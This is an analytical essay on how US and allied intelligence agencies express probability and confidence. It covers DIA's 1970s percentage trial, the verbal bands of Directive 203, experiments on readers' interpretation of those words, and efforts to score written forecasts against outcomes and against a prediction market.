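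The method requires numbers throughout, so the CIA's Office of Political Research had to persuade its analysts to provide them. In June 1975 the CIA published a handbook on the method. According to Marchio, the handbook says it was "relatively easy" to get analysts used to words such as "probable" to switch to numbers. We would expect this if the analysts had been using vague words mainly out of habit. The handbook also warns readers not to treat the numbers as more precise than they were, calling them "always only approximations".

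### The trial of January 1976

Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who became DIA's director in May 1976, told Marchio in a 2014 interview that the idea for a trial had been Graham's. Both men were frustrated with the usual vocabulary and agreed that if "the weatherman could use numbers", analysts could be more precise too. But according to the Intelligence Community Staff's *Review of National Intelligence* (1976), a journal in which the Director of Central Intelligence's staff assessed the agencies' work, the first push came from Ellsworth. He and other senior Defense Department readers had repeatedly complained about phrases such as "it is believed" and "hostilities possibly will".

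The trial began in January 1976 in selected Defense Intelligence Notices and Defense Intelligence Appraisals, two of DIA's regular series of reports. Analysts added percentages to the text, such as 30, 50 or 90, to show the probability that a judgment was valid. They also added letters to show their confidence in the source material, with A for high, B for medium and C for low.

This separated the likelihood of an event from the quality of the sources, which a single word often blurs. An analyst with excellent sources on an undecided government could write 50 percent and A. Another, with one doubtful informant who described a firm plan to attack, might write 70 percent and C. The letters rated only the sources, though, while analytic confidence also depends on the soundness of the reasoning.

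The percentages made only the probability in a forecast precise. "Hostilities will resume (70 percent)" still needs a deadline and a rule for deciding whether a border skirmish counts. Neither Marchio nor the Intelligence Community Staff mentions any requirement for analysts to supply these.

### What 128 readers thought

At the end of the trial, DIA asked 750 readers of the notices whether the markings were useful, and 128 replied. A majority favoured the percentages. They said the figures increased their confidence in the information and in DIA's judgment, and made briefings based on DIA's reports more credible. They thought such markings most useful in reports on current events, less useful in estimates of the future, and least useful in basic reference material. A few wanted the markings moved to the end of each article to make the text read more smoothly.

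The respondents had little enthusiasm for the letters. This is surprising, since the letters came closest to addressing Cordesman's complaint that readers couldn't tell how reliable the data were. Perhaps a bare "B" gave them too little information, because it didn't identify the weakness in the sources, which Cordesman had wanted analysts to explain. This is only a guess, since the Intelligence Community Staff gives no reasons for their reaction.

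The survey is weak evidence of what DIA's readers wanted. Only 17 percent of them replied, and the views of the other 622 are unknown. People who cared about the markings, for or against, were probably more likely to answer than people who had barely noticed them. The Intelligence Community Staff does not say how large the majority was. It could have been as few as 65 people, under 9 percent of those DIA asked.

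DIA asked readers whether they liked the percentages, not whether the percentages were right, and a better response rate would not have fixed that. Respondents said the figures made them trust DIA more, but this was a benefit only if the percentages were well calibrated.

DIA still acted on the survey. In July 1976, according to Marchio, it decided to put percentages on all major judgments and projections in the notices and to drop the letters. It also decided to try similar methods in its estimates and in some reports on the size and organisation of foreign forces. Two years earlier, Graham had suggested a narrower approach, which was to ask readers which military questions most needed numbers and concentrate on those.

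### How long the practice lasted

Marchio found no document recording when DIA stopped using percentages. He writes that the practice continued at least through August 1977 and "probably in some fashion" for about another two years. Both dates rest on interviews he conducted in 2014, according to his book's notes. The first comes from Wilson, who retired that month, and the second from Don Mathis, who wrote Defense Intelligence Notices as a DIA analyst in those years.

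Some documents from the time fit the later date. In May 1978 the Office of Management and Budget reported on a survey of intelligence readers, in which those in the Defense Department's office for international security affairs had singled out DIA's "use of quantitative confidence statements" for praise. DIA's head of production, Vice Admiral W. D. Robertson, was still recommending numbers in a January 1979 memorandum about training in probability. He argued that even simple ones encouraged an analyst to think about "alternatives and their relative likelihoods".

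Intelligence reports still used some numbers afterwards. In 1982 a senior official wrote that the "poets" seemed to have regained the upper hand in national estimates, but he cited a DIA publication as proof that quantification was still popular. DIA may have dropped percentages from one series of reports at a time, without ever deciding to abolish them.

### Why it ended

Marchio writes that the archives have yet to yield a definitive answer on why DIA stopped using percentages. He can document most of the conditions he lists, such as officials leaving and analysts worrying about precision. But he is inferring when he says that any of them caused DIA to stop, and he usually marks the inference with "probably" or "may have".

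He gives most weight to the departure of the sponsors. Nixon's committee of readers ended in 1976, Ellsworth left in January 1977, and Wilson left seven months later. Wilson's successor, Lieutenant General Eugene Tighe, had doubted in 1975 that explicit statements of uncertainty "could be done or would be useful". The timing makes this explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, since Tighe had also been acting director during the trial. The loss of its sponsors may have left the practice without defenders, but it didn't end immediately, as Robertson was recommending numbers two years after Ellsworth left.

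Another possible cause is that most readers did not care. In April 1977 the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published a study of national estimates based on interviews with 97 people who wrote or read intelligence. They seemed satisfied with words like "probably", and none of them mentioned the experiments with numerical scales as an example to follow. The CIA's researchers asked about estimates by all the agencies together, whereas the praise in the budget office's report a year later was for DIA's own work and came from the office that Ellsworth had headed in 1974 and 1975. The most likely explanation for the difference is that a group in the Pentagon wanted numbers and appreciated them, while most other readers gave them little thought.

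This indifference does not show that the words worked. The same CIA researchers conceded that words such as "probably" meant different things to different readers. The State Department official who asked Kent about "serious possibility" in 1951 had also been content with his own reading of the phrase until he heard Kent's. Readers may also have wanted something other than predictions. Another CIA study, which the Intelligence Community Staff summarised in 1976, found that policymakers had little confidence in most predictions. They were more interested in the forces at work in a situation and in what the United States could do about them.

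Several analysts in the trial warned that percentages could suggest "a degree of precision not justified by the data at hand", or by the subjective nature of an analyst's hunch. But DIA knew of this warning when it extended the use of percentages in July 1976, and no document shows that it later changed its mind because of it. DIA could find out whether the warning was justified only by comparing its percentages with events, as researchers did with forecasts in a tournament that began in 2011.

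In Marchio's account, only Mathis's explanation comes from someone who had written the notices. He said that percentages "did not always work well", partly because some analysts had too little training. Some evidence supports this. In August 1977, more than a year after DIA decided to put percentages on every major judgment, a CIA training centre announced a course called "Statistical Concepts for Analysts and Managers". By early 1979 it had taught 210 people, 134 of them from DIA. One CIA employee who took the course told Marchio that, back at his office, he found no support for applying any of it to political analysis.

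Mathis's other reason was that DIA did not consistently track whether its judgments proved accurate. This too is one man's memory after more than 35 years, but it would help explain why the other problems were so hard to solve.

### Writing a number and being scored on it

A percentage makes it possible to score a forecast, but someone still has to check the results. Suppose DIA's analysts had assigned a 90 percent probability to each of 200 judgments about unrelated events, all clear enough to check. If about 180 had proved right, the agency could have answered critics who called the figures false precision. If only 130 had, it could have taught its analysts to be less confident. Without a count, both sides could only repeat their original views, and new officials had no results to consider when they decided whether to keep using percentages.

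In 1974 a government commission on foreign policy was already planning a paper on scoring probabilistic forecasts to assess intelligence reports and the people who wrote them. But the Pentagon's critics, in the complaints that Marchio quotes, wanted analysts to show their evidence, explain their methods and state their uncertainty, all of which a reviewer can check on the day a report appears. DIA's percentages met this kind of demand. An analyst who wrote "70 percent" had complied with the rule, whether or not 70 percent was a good estimate. In Tetlock and Mellers's terms, this was process accountability, even though the analysts were producing the figures needed for outcome accountability.

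The lack of checking also limits what we can learn from DIA about whether fear of blame keeps analysts from giving numbers. Analysts gave numbers when their superiors told them to, which suggests that many could have done so all along. But a number that nobody checks carries little risk for the person who writes it, so even analysts who feared blame could have accepted percentages.

Wilson's comparison with the weatherman leaves out checking forecasts against outcomes. A weather forecaster who announces a 70 percent chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and makes enough forecasts in a year for calibration errors to show. Brier devised his score for weather forecasts in 1950, 25 years before DIA's trial.

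## Official scales of probability words after the Iraq weapons estimate

US intelligence agencies began defining their probability words for readers after a serious error about Iraq. In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded, they issued a National Intelligence Estimate titled *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Its key judgments began with "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs", which marked the claim as a judgment but gave no probability. The estimate then stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and forecast that "if left unchecked, it probably will have a nuclear weapon during this decade".

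The flat statement was clear enough to be proved wrong. After the invasion, inspectors found none of the stockpiles the agencies had described. The nuclear forecast had a probability word and a deadline, but nobody can score it because it applied only if Iraq was "left unchecked", and the invasion prevented that.

The agencies also sorted some judgments into lists of high, moderate and low confidence, and put Iraq's possession of chemical and biological weapons on the high-confidence list. In a paper written in 2019, the National Intelligence University (2024), which teaches US intelligence officers, counts the Iraq estimate among several from the early 2000s in which agencies stated confidence levels without defining them. A reader could take "high confidence" to mean that Iraq almost certainly had the weapons, or that the agencies had excellent sources.

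In March 2005 a presidential inquiry, the WMD Commission, concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. One of the causes it listed was their failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions instead of good evidence. Cordesman had complained about the same failure in 1975. A scale of probability words would not have fixed this, because analysts who felt sure about Iraq's weapons would have chosen "almost certainly".

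The 2004 law that created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also required reviewers to check whether intelligence reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". The law did not explain how "uncertainties" differed from "confidence", and the agencies have argued about the difference ever since.

### "What We Mean When We Say"

One of the first responses to the law came from the National Intelligence Council, the part of ODNI that produces National Intelligence Estimates. The council printed a box of definitions in its reports, headed "What We Mean When We Say", in which it explained that "we judge" and "we assess" introduced judgments, not facts. It also set out its probability words and its criteria for high, moderate and low confidence.

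The early version of the scale had no numbers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues describe it in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* as a ranking of eight terms, from "remote" to "almost certainly". A reader could see that "very likely" meant a higher probability than "likely", but not how much higher. The ranking would still have helped with the Yugoslav estimate of 1951, because the analysts would have had to choose a word above or below "even chance", and "serious possibility" did not show which they meant.

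The agencies had tried numerical definitions again after DIA's experiment. In 1984, following a contentious estimate of Soviet chemical weapons, a committee on weapons and space systems drew up a table matching expressions of likelihood to probability ranges. But the agencies did not have a single official scale until 2015.

### The seven bands of Directive 203

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the 2007 directive on standards for analysis, told analysts to indicate their confidence but did not define the term. In January 2015, James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, signed a new version with seven bands of probability. That version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), gives each band two names. Analysts are supposed to take their terms from one set of names, and if they mix the sets, they must add a note explaining that the paired terms mean the same thing.

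Other organisations define similar words differently. The table compares the US bands with NATO's 2016 scale and the one Britain's Defence Intelligence was using when Ho and colleagues wrote in 2015.

| Phrase in the US directive | US range | NATO range | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | no separate phrase | under 10% ("remote" or "highly unlikely") |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | under 10% ("highly unlikely") | no separate phrase |
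| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | 10–40% | 15–20% |
| "Realistic possibility" (British only) | none | none | 25–50% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | 40–60% | none |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | 60–90% | 55–70% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | over 90% ("highly likely") | 75–85% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | no separate phrase | over 90% |

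American and British analysts call an event with an 85 percent chance "very likely", but NATO analysts call it only "likely". An American analyst would call a 30 percent chance "unlikely", while a British one would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more worrying. NATO's bands have the same boundaries as the ones DIA printed in 1975. The British scale also had gaps, with no phrase for a chance of 12 percent or 22 percent.

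The directive makes it possible to score forecasts roughly. If an analyst calls an event "likely" and it happens, the Brier score is between 0.04 (if the analyst meant 80 percent) and 0.20 (if the analyst meant 55 percent). If it does not happen, the score is between 0.30 and 0.64. These ranges are wide, and a later forecasting tournament showed that rounding forecasts to the official bands makes them less accurate. But an analyst who wrote "likely" cannot claim afterwards to have meant 20 percent, as one of Kent's colleagues could have done with "serious possibility".

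An analyst can still avoid the scale. ODNI asks for a likelihood with every major judgment, but its directive does not mention "may", "might" or "could". A sentence such as "the government could fall" contains none of the fourteen approved phrases, and a reviewer has to decide whether the judgment was important enough to need one. Amendments made by May 2025 dealt with annual training for analysts and the official who hears complaints about bias, and left the seven bands as they were in 2015.

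### Likelihood and confidence

The directive also requires analysts to explain how confident they are in the basis for a judgment. This confidence may depend on the amount and quality of the source material, the reasoning, and the analysts' understanding of the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a probability word in the same sentence. An analyst can write, "The government will probably fall this year. We have high confidence in this judgment because several well-placed sources agree." Writing "we have high confidence that the government will probably fall" breaks the rule.

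The rule followed complaints from senior readers who found such sentences confusing. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance telling the National Intelligence Council and contributors to the President's Daily Brief to state the likelihood of an event separately from their confidence in the judgment. ODNI extended the rule to all agencies in the 2015 directive.

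Likelihood and confidence are still related when an analyst states them in separate sentences. The National Intelligence University illustrates this with two invented examples. An analyst could plausibly write that Sylvania "probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" and have moderate confidence in this. But the university calls it nonsensical to write that Sylvania "almost certainly will invade" and have low confidence, because an analyst with weak evidence should not be almost certain.

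That is usually right, but it depends on what confidence measures. An analyst with no informants in a stable democracy can still be almost certain that there will be no coup tomorrow, because coups in such countries are rare. Confidence in that judgment should be high if it means the soundness of the whole basis for the judgment, but low if it means the quality of the sources on this particular question. The agencies disagreed about what confidence should measure. According to the university, all of them gave most weight to the sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the risk of deception.

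The university also reports that analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default in most of their products. Readers learn very little from a confidence level that rarely changes. One analyst wrote on an internal forum that colleagues were "trying to communicate on one scale concepts that require at least two scales".

A well-known example is the January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the previous year's US presidential election. The agencies assessed that Vladimir Putin and his government had "aspired to help" Donald Trump's chances of winning. The CIA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation had high confidence in this judgment, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. None of them gave a probability, and an annex explained only that high confidence did not mean certainty. The National Security Agency could have thought the claim just as likely as the other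 agencies did but considered the evidence weaker, though a reader might assume it thought the claim less likely.

In January 2025 the CIA announced that it assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of the Covid-19 pandemic was "more likely than a natural origin". Although this was a public statement rather than an intelligence report, it combined confidence with likelihood in a way the directive forbids. "More likely than" is also not one of the official phrases, and could mean 51 percent against 49 or 80 against 20. Readers could tell from the low confidence that the evidence was weak, but not which of these the CIA meant.

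People can also use a low confidence level to dismiss a finding. In June 2025 news organisations reported a preliminary DIA assessment that US air strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth disputed the assessment and stressed that DIA had low confidence in it. Low confidence was a good reason to wait for better evidence, but not a reason to believe the opposite.

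### Testing whether readers follow the scale

Even if analysts use the scale correctly, it helps only if readers know what the words mean. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Each participant read eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave lowest, highest and best estimates of the intended probability.

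The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four formats. Some saw only the words, some could click a link to the official table, and some could hold the mouse over a phrase to see its range. The rest saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
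| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on holding the mouse over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link helped little, partly because fewer than half of the people who had it clicked on it, and those who did looked up an average of two of the eight phrases. Even among those who clicked, the average overlap rose only to 44 percent. Most intelligence readers also have to look up the definitions, which are in a table elsewhere in the document.

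People disagreed more about negative phrases. The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". This matters because intelligence agencies often have to warn about unlikely disasters.

Mandel and Irwin re-analysed the data in 2021, in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, because they thought the overlap figures treated some readers unfairly. Wintle and colleagues had calculated overlap as the part shared by the reader's range and the official range, divided by the whole span the two covered. Suppose a reader takes "likely", officially 55 to 80 percent, to mean 60 to 75. The shared part is 15 points and the span is 25, so the overlap is only 60 percent, even though the reader's whole range falls within the official one. Another reader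 who takes "likely" to mean 40 to 80 percent scores slightly higher, at 62.5 percent, with a range that includes probabilities below 50 percent.

Mandel and Irwin instead calculated how much of the reader's own range fell within the official one. The reader who answered 60 to 75 gets 100 percent, and the reader who answered 40 to 80 still gets 62.5. Agreement was higher in every format, but the brackets still worked best, and the link and the mouse-over still did about equally well. After the analysis set aside the effects of the different phrases, format accounted for about 21 percent of the variation in agreement, a large effect by the usual standards of psychology.

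### Words, numbers or both

The brackets combined words with numbers, so the experiment could not show whether the words contributed anything. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reported another experiment, which added a format with numbers alone. It used the NATO scale and analysed answers from 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Participants saw the scale, then read an invented forecast about 1,000 civilians in a humanitarian crisis. One group read that it was "likely" or "unlikely" that half would survive, or that half would die. A second group saw the same words with the NATO range, and a third saw only the range, such as "60% - 90%".

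| Format | Average overlap with the NATO range | Best estimates inside the NATO range | Best estimates of about 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Words and numbers | 72% | 69% | 9% |
| Numbers only | 75% | 69% | 6% |

Adding words to the numbers made no significant difference to agreement. People who saw only words gave almost the same median estimate for "likely" and "unlikely", close to 50 percent. Many of them were probably using 50 percent to mean "I don't know". About 11 percent of the words-only group gave 50 percent as their lowest, highest and best estimate, compared with 0.3 percent in each of the other groups. Mandel and Irwin interpret that answer as a sign that the person could not translate the word into a number.

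Agreement was still worse in the words-only group after Mandel and Irwin removed everyone who had answered about 50 percent. The scenario may have exaggerated the problem by suggesting that answer, since "half of these civilians" was the only proportion in the forecast for people who saw no range. Agreement was also worse in the words-only group among people who had chosen to look at the NATO scale again just before answering.

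In both experiments, people who saw numbers had an easy task because they could copy the range in front of them. This doesn't undermine the result, because a reader who copies the analyst's range has received the analyst's message. But the experiments tested communication, not judgment, and none of the participants had to make a decision. The participants were also members of the public, not officials who read such reports every day. Those officials might know the scale better, although the analysts and policy officers Wark surveyed in 1964 disagreed widely about several common phrases.

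### Scales that match how people use the words

If readers do not follow the official definitions, an agency could change the definitions to match what readers already take the phrases to mean. Ho and colleagues tried this with 34 Canadian intelligence analysts, who rated how well each of eight phrases described probabilities from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. The researchers averaged the ratings to produce a curve for each phrase, which was highest at the probability the phrase fitted best. They set the boundary between two neighbouring phrases at the point where the phrases' curves crossed.

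They tested the resulting scale on 27 British analysts, counting how often an analyst's own understanding of a phrase fell within the range the scale gave it. This happened 79 percent of the time with the new scale, compared with 53 percent with the US scale and 56 percent with the British one. For most phrases, the analysts' understanding was closer to the US definition than to the British one.

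The official scales matched analysts' understanding of the words worst at the high and low ends. On average, the Canadian analysts thought "remote chance" best described a probability of 23 percent, and "very unlikely" 19 percent. In the US directive, "remote" means 5 percent at most. The analysts also treated "very likely" and "almost certainly" as practically the same, at about 83 percent.

A scale that follows ordinary usage therefore has wide bands at the ends, which is a serious drawback. A 2 percent chance of a nuclear attack calls for different plans from a 15 percent chance, and an analyst with only one phrase for both can't convey the difference. Wintle and colleagues also raise this problem and suggest reserving some words for extreme probabilities. But readers would then have to learn special meanings for those words, and they had failed to do that with the existing scales.

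### The case for numbers and the defence of words

Dhami and Mandel (2020), in *Words or numbers*, conclude from research of this kind that intelligence agencies should reconsider their reliance on words. They accept that numbers are harder to get from analysts and that readers who are bad at arithmetic may misunderstand them. But they argue that training and practice can reduce these problems, whereas the problems with words are inherent.

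The experience of a Canadian intelligence unit gives some support to their view of training. Alan Barnes, who worked there, promoted the use of numbers beside words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues' summary of his account, analysts at first resisted the numbers, especially percentages, because they thought readwould assume the figures came from scientific calculation. Later they grew used to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgments they were making. This is Barnes's own account of a practice he promoted, but the unit kept it going for much longer than DIA is known to have done in the 1970s.

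Words can also influence a decision regardless of the odds they convey. In an experiment that Wintle and colleagues cite, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when they read that there was "some possibility" it would work as when they read that this was "quite uncertain", though other participants had assigned the two phrases the same probability. An analyst who is supposed to stay out of policy can therefore push a reader towards a policy by choosing one phrase over another.

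Defenders of words reply that even the official scale requires too much precision. In The Cipher Brief, an online national security publication, a former writer and editor of intelligence assessments complains that analysts must think in steps of five percentage points. The writer argues that no human can forecast human behaviour so finely, though analysts can give a general range. However, only the two bands at the ends of the US scale are that narrow, and "likely" covers 25 points. The objection is stronger at the boundaries, where an analyst choosing between "roughly even chance" and "likely" must decide whether the probability is just below or just above 55 percent.

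The same writer says that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they handled used the directive's framework, and that analysts often wrote "likely" and "unlikely" because these words worked better than percentages. But both words are on the official scale. If analysts use them without intending the official ranges, a reader who looks up "likely" in the table will find a definition the analyst didn't intend. This is one person's impression, not a count, but it suggests that an official scale can define words without ensuring that analysts use them that way.

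Numbers can also be ambiguous. Ho and colleagues point out that readers may take a single figure to mean "at least", "at most", "about" or "exactly" that much. They recommend combining words with numbers when the evidence is too poor for numbers alone. The experiment with the NATO scale suggests that adding words does little harm to understanding, since readers understood the combination about as well as the range alone. An agency could therefore keep its familiar words and put a number beside each one.

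### Blame for missed threats and false alarms

Agencies have kept using probability words even though they have known about the problems with them since Kent's time. Tetlock and Mellers argued in 2011 that the way politicians assign blame gives agencies a reason to resist numbers. They call this pattern of blame "accountability ping-pong". When an agency misses a threat, critics demand more warnings, so it starts to warn on weaker evidence. This leads to false alarms, which other critics attack, and the agency becomes more reluctant to warn until it misses another threat.

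None of this makes the agency better at telling real threats from false ones. Suppose its analysts rank 100 governments from most to least likely to fall, and 20 of them do fall. If the agency warns about the top 10, it might be right about 8, with 2 false alarms and 12 missed collapses. If it warns about the top 50, it might be right about 18, with 32 false alarms and 2 missed collapses. The ranking is the same in both cases, and criticism has changed only how many of the ranked governments the agency warns about.

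Vague words make this change hard to see. If an agency starts calling a coup "a real possibility" instead of "unlikely", it may have new evidence, or it may only be more afraid of missing a coup. If the agency gave a probability of a coup for each government, readers could tell which explanation was right. Policymakers could then decide for themselves how high the risk must be before they act, and they could see whether the analysts got better over time at ranking governments by risk.

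Tetlock and Mellers doubt that politicians would welcome this choice, since few would want to say publicly how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing one radiological bomb attack. They suggest that agencies could offer several versions of an accuracy score, with different penalties for missed threats and false alarms, and let elected officials argue about which to use.

Tetlock and Mellers's two main examples, the September 2001 attacks and the Iraq weapons estimate, fit this account but do not establish a cycle, and the error in the Iraq estimate had other causes, such as bad sources. They also admit that their curves showing how much accuracy agencies lose are "purely speculative", and nobody had the data to measure the loss. If they are right about the motive, though, a scale of words is a reform that a cautious agency can accept. It addresses complaints about vagueness,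 while a band as wide as 55 to 80 percent leaves analysts some protection if things turn out badly.

### What reviewers check

Under the directive, analysts must "not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". ODNI also tells them to reduce ambiguity about the likelihood, timing and nature of an event, which is most of what a forecast must specify before anyone can score it. It adds that clear meaning "permits assessment for accuracy when all necessary information is available".

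But ODNI does not require anyone to make that assessment. Each agency must run a programme that evaluates its reports against the standards, and report on it to ODNI each year. ODNI also conducts its own reviews across the agencies and prepares findings for Congress. The directive does not require agencies to keep a list of their forecasts, find out what happened or calculate a score. Accuracy is still only one of nine standards of analytic method, up from eight in 2007.

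Even the accuracy standard is partly about wording, since it requires that the message a reader receives "should be the one the analyst intended to send". By that test, the experiments on probability words are evidence against the official scale, but they don't measure how good the forecasts were.

Reviewers might not even agree about method. In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, van Gelder (2019) asks whether the scale ODNI uses to rate reports is reliable, meaning that different reviewers would give the same report similar marks, and whether it is valid, meaning that it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Both questions are hard for outsiders to answer because the document describing the scale did not appear to be public.

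Tetlock and Mellers had proposed a way to check such ratings. Agencies already had managers' ratings of how well analysts followed approved methods. If they also scored the analysts' forecasts, they could see whether the highest-rated analysts were the most accurate. The agencies were in effect relying heavily on an untested assumption that good method produces good forecasts. They also taught all new analysts techniques for avoiding biased thinking, which Tetlock and Mellers said had no evidence behind them.

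The directive gives agencies most of what they need to run such a test, since they could check whether 55 to 80 percent of the events they call "likely" happen. If only 40 percent did, reviewers in the directive's review programme could still give the reports full marks for expressing uncertainty properly.

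## Scoring written intelligence reports after the event

Researchers can score reports that contain no numbers if readers agree on what probabilities the words imply. Lehner and colleagues built a method on this idea in 2012. They asked several people to read a report and write down the probability it implied for each event, then scored those figures as if they had appeared in the report. Such figures are called imputed probabilities. The method did not depend on agencies wanting the results. This was useful because *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) had found that many people in US intelligence resisted measuring accuracy and preferred to judge reports by critical review.

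### How imputed probabilities work

The method has five steps.

1. Researchers list the future events that a report forecasts, keeping close to its wording. They leave out events that depend on a condition.
2. Several readers go through the report, and each writes down the probability that the text implies for each event, ignoring their own opinion.
3. The researchers check how far the readers agree and average their figures.
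4. Other people, who have seen neither the report nor the readers' figures, find out whether each event happened.
5. The researchers score the averages against the outcomes.

The third step tests the report as well as the readers. Lehner and colleagues recognised that if readers' figures differed too much, it would be hard to claim that a document had forecast anything.

One of their examples comes from a National Intelligence Estimate of January 2007 on Iraq. Its authors wrote that Turkey was "determined to eliminate" the safe haven in northern Iraq of the Kurdistan People's Congress, a Kurdish armed group. The researchers asked three readers how likely the text made it that Turkey would do so by July 2009. The readers answered 70, 30 and 50 percent, which would give these Brier scores:

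| Reader | Imputed probability | Score if Turkey eliminated the safe haven | Score if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Second | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Third | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average of the three | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first two readers would give the same sentence opposite scores whatever Turkey did, as Kent's colleagues would have done with the Yugoslav estimate. The average hides their disagreement because it looks like a clear statement that the odds were even. They disagreed because "determined" describes what Turkey wanted, not whether it would succeed. In the end, the researchers could not score the sentence because the two people who checked the outcome disagreed about whether Turkey had eliminated the safe haven.

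Lehner and colleagues had readers assign probabilities to the forecasts in 14 documents, based on their wording. Nine documents came from Stratfor, three came from the military publisher Jane's, and two were National Intelligence Estimates. Together they contained 237 forecast events. Agreement among the three people who read every document was about 0.70, on a scale where 1 means identical answers. But one of these readers gave an average probability of 71 percent and another 62 percent, so some people consistently interpreted the same words as stronger. The researchers could determine the outcomes of 187 events.

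The average gap between the documents' imputed probabilities and the outcomes was 36 percentage points, not much better than the 50 points that anyone gets by always answering 50 percent. But the forecasts were well calibrated, with the probabilities differing from actual frequencies by an average of 11 points. According to Lehner and colleagues, the gap was large because authors skip obvious forecasts and describe events they expect to happen, so most of the imputed probabilities lay between 70 and 90 percent. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who published only 75 percent forecasts would have an average gap of 37.5 points.

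A report's error score therefore means little on its own. It means more when somebody else has answered the same questions.

### Intelligence reports against a prediction market

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared forecasts in restricted intelligence reports with those from the US intelligence agencies' own prediction market. The 41 reports, from October 2012 to May 2014, covered more than 30 regions, and each gave the joint view of expert analysts from several agencies. In the market, staff bet points on events, and the price of a bet served as a probability.

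The researchers turned forecasts in the reports into 99 questions for the market, wording 71 precisely and leaving 28 fuzzy. They illustrate the difference with an invented report whose authors "cannot rule out" that one group might seek to confront another group's militia. The precise question is whether fighting between the two will kill at least 100 people within a week, before 1 January 2014. The fuzzy one is only whether elements of the first group will "seek to confront" the militia.

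Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports read them. For each question, a reader first gave a personal forecast, then read the report and gave the probability it implied. The reader then adjusted that figure for events since publication and gave an updated personal forecast. The readers had other jobs, so none covered every report, and 16 of the questions had only one reader. The researchers compared each imputed probability with the market's price on the day the reader submitted it.

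| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Reports, as readers understood them | 0.416 |
| Reports, adjusted by readers for later events | 0.394 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.371 |
| Prediction market | 0.302 |

The error here is the difference between the probability and the outcome, without squaring. This measure is easy to understand, but unlike the Brier score, it rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance should expect an error of 0.42 if they report 70 percent, but only 0.30 if they report 100 percent. Stastny and Lehner also calculated Brier scores and reached the same conclusions.

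The market's participants had the advantage of news that appeared after the reports did, because the researchers posted the questions between 13 and 237 days after publication. But the market's lead shrank with the delay, from 0.17 for delays of up to 35 days to 0.02 for delays of more than 50, when it should have grown if fresh news explained it. Readers who adjusted the reports' forecasts for recent events closed only a small part of the gap.

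Neither the reports nor the market did well by other standards. When the reports implied a chance of 60 to 80 percent, only 8 of 24 events happened, and when the market gave that chance, only 4 of 15 did. About 18 of all 99 events happened, so answering 0 percent to everything would have given an average error of about 0.18 and beaten both. Nobody could have known that in advance, but it shows how far both sources overestimated the chance of dramatic events. The questions' strict wording may have contributed, since fighting can break out without killing 100 people in a week, but it was not the main cause, because the reports' error was about the same on the fuzzy questions.

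The readers often disagreed about what the reports meant. For 83 of the questions, at least two people had read the report, and on 22 of these the probabilities they imputed to it differed by at least 50 percentage points. Stastny and Lehner treat such wide variation as evidence that a report "did not in fact make a meaningful forecast". By that standard, the reports made no meaningful forecast on more than a quarter of the 83 questions. The true share may be higher, because about half of these questions had only two readers, and additional readers could only have widened the range of probabilities or left it unchanged.

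In 37 cases, readers moved their own forecast away from the report's. For example, one started at 60 percent, thought the report implied 75, and went down to 25. The new forecast was more accurate in 32 of these cases, which suggests that readers learned from the reports' explanations even when they rejected the conclusions.

### Did the readers report their own opinions?

David Mandel, who had studied how people interpret official probability words, objected in 2019 that the imputed probabilities did not measure the reports. The readers had just given their own forecast for an event when the researchers asked them to use the same scale to rate what the report implied. Mandel thought it unrealistic to expect readers to ignore their own figure, especially when the text was hard to translate into a number.

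Mandel supported this with the study's own data. Across 258 pairs of answers, readers' personal forecasts had a correlation of 0.52 with the probabilities they imputed to the reports. Readers who forecast more accurately themselves also imputed more accurate probabilities, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers. In his view, the study had compared the market with these five readers, who were analysts outside it. He found no significant difference in accuracy between their personal forecasts and the market's.

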